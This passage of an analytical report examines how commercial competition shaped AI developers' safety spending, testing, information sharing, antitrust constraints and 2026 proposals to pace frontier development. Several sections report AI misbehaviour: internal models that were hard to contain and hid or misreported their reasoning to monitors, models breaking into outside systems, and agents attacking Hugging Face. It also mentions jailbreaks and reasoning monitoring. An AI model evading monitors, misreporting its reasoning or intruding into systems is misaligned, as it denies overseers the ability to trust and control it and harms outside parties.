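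*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests a simpler explanation, that each weakening of the policy came at a higher valuation. Anthropic removed the promise to pause the same month it raised $30 billion. The timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic raised money so often in 2025 and 2026 that almost any policy change would have fallen close to a funding round. The essay is more convincing on how little investors seemed to mind. SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management from 0 to 5, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. The company's valuation then rose by more than $900 billion.

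### Compute, staff and testing time

Figures on how much developers spend on safety are scarce. Gan's figure of 5% of compute, for instance, is an assumption. The best-known pledge came from OpenAI. In July 2023, it promised to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on research into controlling AI much smarter than people. The work would run over four years, led by its new Superalignment team.

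Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute. Fortune relied on about half a dozen anonymous sources, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, publicly supported part of the account. When he resigned that month, he wrote that his team had struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. In his reply to Leike, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

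OpenAI may not have technically broken its promise, since it had until 2027 to provide the compute. But the promise covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, so if its compute grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16. The fall suggests that some of the people who knew the work best thought they could do it better elsewhere. Because many left by choice, it doesn't show that OpenAI cut the budget for their work.

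There is more evidence about testing time, although most of it comes from anonymous sources. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that in May 2024 the company squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen, and sent invitations to the launch party before the tests were over. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

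OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. In 2025 it said automated tests had made its testing process more efficient. That could well be true, and a small improvement to a familiar model needs less testing than GPT-4 did. But automated tests find only the kinds of problems somebody thought to look for. A fall in testing time from six months to a few days would be hard to explain by efficiency alone, particularly for models that can do much more than GPT-4 could.

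Developers might spend too little on safety research even without a pressing launch date. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that much of this research has a large upfront cost and benefits that spill over to competitors. Suppose that a new way to detect deception in models costs $100 million to develop and would save each of three developers $60 million. It would save them $180 million in total, but no developer would pay for it alone. A race makes this worse because safety research, unlike capability research, mostly doesn't bring in customers.

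### What staff said in 2026

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that "competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because falling behind is too damaging. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026), he wanted companies to report accidents and near misses, meet minimum safety standards and let outsiders confirm that they do.

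Benton published his reasons three days after a colleague's resignation, which attracted far more attention. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure, though he didn't call it fake. Coxon also thought that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

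Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

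Critics saw Coxon's resignation as part of a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the largest companies. Coxon said he had decided to leave on his own and sought advice afterwards. Benton has an interest in independent evaluation, since he now does it for a living. But he worked on safety at Anthropic, so he was well placed to see what resources it had. Neither he nor Coxon gave figures. Their testimony is good evidence that informed employees thought safety work was falling behind, but it doesn't show how much more money or time the work needed. Hubinger's reply is stronger evidence than either resignation, because he was criticising his own department's progress while still running it.

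In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, citing more than two dozen anonymous sources. In tests, these models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

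OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed. It also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which matters because some staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. A developer that did so would give up sales but could still use the models to speed up its own research, and the models could still do damage from inside the company.

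Nobody outside the companies can check what the anonymous sources described, and employees can observe an executive's decisions more easily than the reasons for them. Still, two dozen sources is a lot for such an account, and many employees own shares whose value the story could lower. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time on the morning the story appeared. The story may not have caused the fall, and the price had recovered by later that week, when the company's finance chief sold shares at $90 or more.

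### Delays and restricted releases

Developers have also given up some sales for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at hacking. It gave access to selected organisations so they could find and repair weaknesses in their software first. Epoch AI later confirmed a jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but was less sure how much the model helped find them.

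The restriction was real, but short and imperfect. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos on the day it was announced. The restriction may have cost Anthropic less than it seems, because customers already wanted more than it could supply. A developer with idle chips would have lost more by keeping its best model off the market.

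OpenAI held back Astra at a time when it needed new funding. In August it said it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level. The model could find unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. Business Standard reports that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

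The April 2025 framework had called for OpenAI to halt development of a model at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the written policy probably had some effect. The delay can't have been long, though, since Astra was already competing with Claude in the third quarter. The delay also followed a very public accident, and OpenAI might have slowed down to avoid another one, for commercial as well as moral reasons.

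According to The Indian Express, Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to protect it better against theft, and suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises after its models broke into outside systems. The suspensions are better evidence of restraint than the delay. Protecting a model from theft keeps it away from criminals and hostile governments, but it also protects property worth billions of dollars, so a purely commercial company would do it too.

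Business customers give developers another reason to be careful. Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that companies want models they can easily control and understand, and that Anthropic's safety work therefore helps its sales (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). Some customers pay more for Anthropic's models when cheaper ones are available. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. These figures don't show whether customers were paying for safety or for better answers.

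As Trout argues, this commercial reason for care is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. The Hugging Face attack was an accident of this kind. Insurance could in principle make developers pay for such risks in advance, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

### Separating money from other motives

A developer's leaders might hurry because they want revenue, but they might also fear that China will build AGI first, want to solve hard scientific problems, or sincerely think the danger is small. Any of these motives would lead to fast development and short testing, so evidence that commercial pressure is responsible has to come from cases where the motives would lead to different behavior.

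OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Competition for customers and attention explains that date much better than scientific curiosity or a desire to keep the United States ahead of China, because neither gave OpenAI a reason to launch a day before Google.

The way American developers treat each other also suggests that fear of China is not their main motive. They hide methods from each other and compete for the same investors. If they were mainly worried about China, they should welcome each other's progress and share methods wherever the law allowed. China may still have a small influence. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that safety compromises were inevitable when companies competed both with each other and with rising Chinese firms. But he was more hopeful about agreements to control the pace among American developers than about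 preventing a global race, according to a translation of his statement in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the danger. People at Anthropic understood it well, he wrote, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to reach AGI first. If he is right, the two companies behaved in much the same way despite their different views of the danger, which suggests that sincere optimism isn't the main cause of the haste. But this is one person's impression, and Anthropic's staff could still underestimate how dangerous their own haste is.

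Scientific ambition is a better explanation for building very capable models than for selling them so soon, because researchers could satisfy their curiosity with a model that was never released. If developers started keeping their strongest models for internal use, product revenue would explain their speed less well, and ambition or the hope of reaching AGI first would explain it better.

Fear of a less careful rival is the hardest motive to separate from the desire for profit. Coxon and Benton both blamed competition, which could also arise between nonprofits that distrusted each other. The accusation that executives put profits first comes mainly from Mills's anonymous sources. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and refused the US government's terms for using its models, at the risk of losing government business. This conduct fits fear of falling behind somewhat better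 than a simple wish for revenue. But commercial investment funds the rivals that Anthropic fears, and it makes falling behind them more expensive.

If every rival verifiably slowed down, a developer that had raced only out of fear would have no reason to continue, but one that wanted revenue could still gain by being the first to speed up again.

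## What rivals share and what competition law allows

Developers that hide their training methods from each other still exchange warnings about attacks, and they have tested each other's models and issued joint statements. Anthropic's leaders have said that competition law hinders further cooperation. The law restricts agreements to slow down, but it allows developers to share much more safety research than they have so far.

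### Warnings about attacks and misuse

Most of the regular sharing goes through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the industry founded in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee. Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, does not belong to it, and neither does any Chinese developer. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to exchange information voluntarily. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to settle what it should cover. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

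- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- **Threats**, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as signs that a model could help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act without human direction.

Members have a lot to gain from sharing vulnerabilities. Suppose each of the six finds ten serious flaws a year, and half of these also affect any given rival's model. If everyone shares, each member learns of 25 more flaws a year in its own model. It gives up only the small advantage of having rivals whose models are easier to trick.

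Developers have more to lose commercially from sharing information about capabilities. A developer that reports what its unreleased model can do also reveals how far ahead it is, and customers pay for the ability to work without supervision. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared information of all three kinds. But the examples it gives are security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols, and a rival would learn little about a coming product from any of them.

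The full agreement is not public, as the forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, so outsiders can't judge whether or how it is enforced. The commenter also sees an advantage in privacy. A company's lawyers might let rivals see safety research that they would not let the company publish, because the risk of bad publicity would be lower.

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese developers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the article *Frontier Model Forum*. Without such sharing, a developer whose accounts Anthropic had closed could move to OpenAI. This cooperation protects the companies' revenue, so it's weak evidence that they would cooperate even to their own disadvantage.

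Companies give up even less when they issue public warnings. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter saying organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The warning may well have been justified, but several signatories also sell security services.

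### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic took a larger risk in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that they wouldn't block the tests.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Both companies published findings that a competitor could use to win customers, but each also had its models checked by outside experts with no reason to be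 lenient.

However, each company in the exercise tested only models that the other already sold, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) notes. A customer could have run many of the same tests, and the results came too late to keep a dangerous model from reaching the public. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it would show a rival what the developer planned to release.

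Researchers at rival companies also write papers together. In July 2025 about 40 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which argues that developers should try to preserve their ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. The paper recommends a safety practice that every developer could adopt, and it contains no method for making a model more capable.

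### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had made their discoveries independently. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) calls joint communications between the two companies rare. Both had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

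OpenAI and Anthropic said the encryption weaknesses they found posed no immediate threat to the public. According to Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν*, the companies also said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always been there, and did not affect the US government's cryptographic standards. They promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that both are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

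With these steps, each company gave up the credit it could have earned for publishing a remarkable result, and each has to pay for a faster migration. But neither promised to stop looking for such results. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both to suspend their cryptography research, and they answered that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries." They may be right, but they agreed only on how to handle the danger, not on how fast to pursue the research.

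In all these cases, developers share what helps them defend their models and withhold training methods, unreleased models and release plans. They will accept some embarrassment, as Anthropic did when it reported that o3 was better aligned, but they have not given up anything that would make them lose their position in the market. This looks like commercial self-interest, though a competition lawyer would also advise them not to exchange release plans.

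### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans agreements "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a developer acting alone can delay its model for as long as it likes. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that rivals' similar behaviour doesn't by itself prove that they agreed on it.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, or "per se". If competitors agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, a court will usually condemn the agreement without asking whether it did harm or had a good motive. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm in each case.

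If two developers tell each other about a jailbreak, both products get safer and the companies compete for customers as hard as before. If they agree instead to hold back their next models for three months, customers wait, and neither company has to worry that the other will release first. A pause is meant to remove that worry, but a cartel's agreement to limit output does the same for its members.

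A safety motive may not help much even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the law assumes that competition is good and does not let an industry decide otherwise. Developers could answer that a safer model is a better product, a benefit the law recognises. That argument works better for a few weeks of extra testing than for a long halt meant to protect people who aren't customers.

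The Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), states and private plaintiffs can all enforce the law. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Only the DOJ can bring criminal charges. A criminal case against companies that publicly agreed on a safety measure seems very unlikely, but executives can go to prison for joining a cartel, so they have a personal reason to be careful.

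### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

The most detailed analysis of these rules for AI is *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, by the lawyer Nicholas Felstead (2025). He thinks that testing each other's models, sharing accident reports and jointly building models for safety research are unlikely to raise serious problems, and that most of these activities would probably survive a challenge under the rule of reason. He sees more danger in exchanging release dates or pricing plans, which could help companies coordinate even without an agreement. Two developers also could not lawfully agree on a minimum price in order to fund safety research, or agree that one would serve businesses and the other consumers.

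Agreements to pause are the hardest case. Felstead examines four versions that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers stop work on a model, and on similar ones, after it fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

| Version | What developers do | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, with no commitment | Little |
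| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause when any party's model fails | Considerable, since a court could treat it as a limit on output and illegal in itself |
| Mutual auditor | Each makes a separate contract with the same auditor, and pauses when told that anyone's model has failed | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
| Legal requirement | They pause because a law or regulation says so | None |

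The legally safest private arrangement for pausing is also the weakest, because developers promise nothing, so one that is worried about its rivals can't rely on them. An agreement to pause would give developers something to rely on, but they could not enforce it if a court found it illegal. Only a government can offer both a binding commitment and legal safety.

Felstead also finds a possible problem in one of the industry's earliest promises to cooperate, OpenAI's Charter commitment to stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but helping the rival would presumably need the rival's consent. That would make the help an agreement, which might break competition law.

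### Precedents for lawful joint research

Congress dealt with a similar worry in 1984, when American companies were arguing that the threat of lawsuits discouraged joint research and held back the country's technology. The National Cooperative Research Act, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Partners who notify the DOJ and the FTC are also liable only for a successful plaintiff's actual losses, instead of three times that amount. In 1987 a group of American chipmakers founded Sematech to do joint research on manufacturing and registered it under the Act, while continuing to compete with each other in selling chips.

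Felstead thinks the Act would already cover developers that designed safety tests together under a contract. It wouldn't cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict what the partners sell. He suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

He also recommends copying the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from advanced AI. Frontier Model Forum (2026) has also called for clearer protections for companies that share safety information.

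The agencies could act without Congress. They issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines presumed that a research collaboration was lawful if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it. Three or four leading AI developers working together would struggle to meet that condition. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by the summer, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

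A company can ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over a proposed arrangement. No AI developer had apparently asked for one by the time Felstead wrote, perhaps because the DOJ can decline to answer and leave the company more exposed. A favourable letter would not bind private plaintiffs or a later administration.

Companies can also use joint research to avoid safety work. In 1969 the DOJ accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay equipment that reduced pollution. They had agreed to share their patents, so none could gain an advantage by developing the equipment first. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation. AI developers could delay an expensive safeguard in the same way if none would gain an advantage by finishing it. An exemption for safety cooperation would therefore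 have to distinguish agreements that delay a dangerous product from those that delay a safeguard.

### European law

The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, and it presumes harm from the most obvious ones, such as price-fixing. Unlike defendants in an American per se case, companies can in principle still defend any agreement by proving that it is necessary for benefits that reach consumers and that enough competition remains. In practice, an agreement to limit output is difficult to defend this way.

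A 2023 EU regulation exempts joint research from the ban on anticompetitive agreements if the competitors' combined market share is no more than 25%. Leading AI developers would probably exceed that share in some markets, and partners that agree to limit output or sales generally lose the exemption. European law is therefore also more permissive of joint safety research than of a joint pause. The EU's AI Act requires every developer of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so developers don't need to agree on those duties among themselves.

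### The subscribers' lawsuit

The first test of the American rules in this area came on 18 September 2026, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which gives subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs date the agreement mainly to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably to an essay in which Amodei called for slower development.

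The plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that they rely on public statements, have no leaked documents or secret witnesses, and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a waiver from competition law, and the plaintiffs treat this as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

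The case looks weak on the public evidence. Several chief executives praised the same idea, but that falls short of a commitment to do anything in particular, and the plaintiffs would also have to show that they received worse products as a result. The suit could still discourage cooperation, because a developer that openly asks whether a safety measure is legal now knows that a plaintiff may quote the question against it.

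The possible damages are hard to estimate. If 10 million subscribers each lost $1 a month in value for a year, the companies would owe $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. With 50 million subscribers and a loss of $5 a month, the tripled total would be $9 billion. In mid-November a judge refused SpaceX's request to separate the claims against it from the rest of the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

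### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei's essay asked the government to mediate between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that these talks seemed to concern safety measures, not a broad agreement to slow down. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the companies were also working on an industry standards body. Amodei and Altman may not really disagree about the law, since discussing safety tests needs much less legal protection than discussing how fast to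 build models.

Officials were mostly hostile to an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who ran the DOJ's antitrust division under President Biden, thought genuine safety work needed no exemption because the law didn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern, and the DOJ was considering new guidance.

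The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of antitrust experts in November. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, including prompt business review letters. One thought any explicit coordination would require guidance or an exemption. Another thought that developers had already shown they would not put safety first and that the government should regulate them directly. The Chamber didn't publish how many experts answered, so its summary is more useful as a collection of arguments than as a poll.

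Congress was considering a narrower measure. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from their models. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December. The proposal would give clear protection to the kind of sharing that already happens, including sharing that protects revenue, but would not cover an agreement on the pace of AI development.

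### Who would gain from an exemption

Smaller competitors fear that the leading developers would use an antitrust exemption to protect themselves. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts among lawmakers.

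The fear that safety agreements could exclude smaller competitors is reasonable. If the leading developers agreed that nobody should release a model above a certain capability without a $500 million testing programme, Anthropic could pay for it with about three days of revenue at its third-quarter pace. A start-up with $200 million could not pay for it. The testing might be worth the money, but the companies that set the requirement would also have removed a competitor.

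Even a programme that makes software safer can raise competition concerns. According to aicentral, an article in ProMarket argued that Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview might violate the Sherman Act, because the selected organisations got exclusive access to a powerful model and shared technical information. Restricting access to a dangerous model necessarily gives an advantage to those who can use it.

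The scope of the protection developers want also matters. Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Such an exemption would give them power over their whole market, so a public body would need to decide when a slowdown was justified and when it had to end.

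### Whether the law is the real obstacle

Competition law is a poor explanation for why developers don't share more safety research. A company can publish a safety method without making an agreement with anyone. It can also let an outside evaluator test an unreleased model and publish the results. Neither step needs an antitrust waiver, yet developers have resisted giving evaluators full control over publication because they fear losing secrets to competitors. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

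Legal caution probably slows sharing between developers. The Forum's members took 20 months from its founding to sign an agreement on sharing, and lawyers spent at least part of that time defining the agreement's scope. But the lawyers may have been protecting trade secrets as much as avoiding a lawsuit, and the law did not prevent the agreement.

Competition law matters much more when developers want to slow down. A developer that slows down alone breaks no rule but can lose customers to its rivals. If all the leading developers agreed to slow down together, each would lose far fewer customers, but they could face triple damages for the agreement.

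A waiver would therefore remove an obstacle to a joint slowdown without giving any developer a reason to join one. A developer that expected to win the race, or needed next quarter's growth to raise money, could still refuse. Developers that want a common limit can also ask for a law that imposes one, since obeying it would not violate the Sherman Act.

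## The 2026 attempts to agree on slower development

In the second half of 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all publicly supported some form of restraint. A slowdown would reduce a developer's sales, so agreeing to one takes much more willingness to cooperate than exchanging jailbreaks does. The leaders' firm commitments were mostly to let outsiders inspect their work. For slower progress, they asked governments to arrange it or said they would slow down only if their rivals did.

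### What the employees asked for

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that once AI automates AI research, capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories thought society might need "the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

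This request is more modest than asking for a slowdown. Someone who thought AI should keep advancing at full speed for now could still want a way to slow it later. That may be why so many senior people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. IFP, a policy research group, puts the eventual number of signatures at over 1,300.

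According to the statement, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Several signatories would themselves have to decide whether to slow down, so they know the pressure first-hand. But the claim also suits them, because it excuses companies that don't slow down. The statement also doesn't distinguish the pressure to earn money from the fear that a less careful rival will get ahead.

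The statement committed no company to anything. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. By early September Pachocki was willing to go further, writing that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until shared safety standards were in place.

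### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei started the public debate with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed continuing training and technical progress, but slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up.

Amodei saw little point in a slowdown when others proposed one in 2023, because he didn't know what developers would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out serious cyberattacks, so researchers could not study how such failures happen. Current models do fail in these ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

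Two developments had changed his mind about the urgency. One was the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's.
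2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. Unlike those supervisors, who have legal powers, evaluators invited by a developer can only report what they see.

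Fudenberg and Koh suggested that evaluators could make a later agreement easier to keep by revealing a secret burst of training, though evaluators don't slow a developer down themselves. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. In October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating how much the evaluators could publish.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too. Hassabis thought the essay pointed to the right path. He linked it to his own July proposal for an industry standards body, which would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe, as Business Standard reports. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review each other's models before release.

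Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then qualified his support, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would do little about the danger that most worried Amodei. A model that speeds up research inside a company will do so whether or not the company sells it, so developers that only withheld products would lose revenue and keep racing.

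These replies were friendly enough that a group of subscribers sued, alleging that they amounted to an illegal agreement. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan. The evaluators were the only part of the four men's discussion that became a firm promise, and only Anthropic and OpenAI made it.

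### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were among those who attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

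The accord takes up about a page. It describes four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
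- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These government-backed meetings give rivals a chance to talk about safety, and may be the accord's most useful feature for later cooperation.

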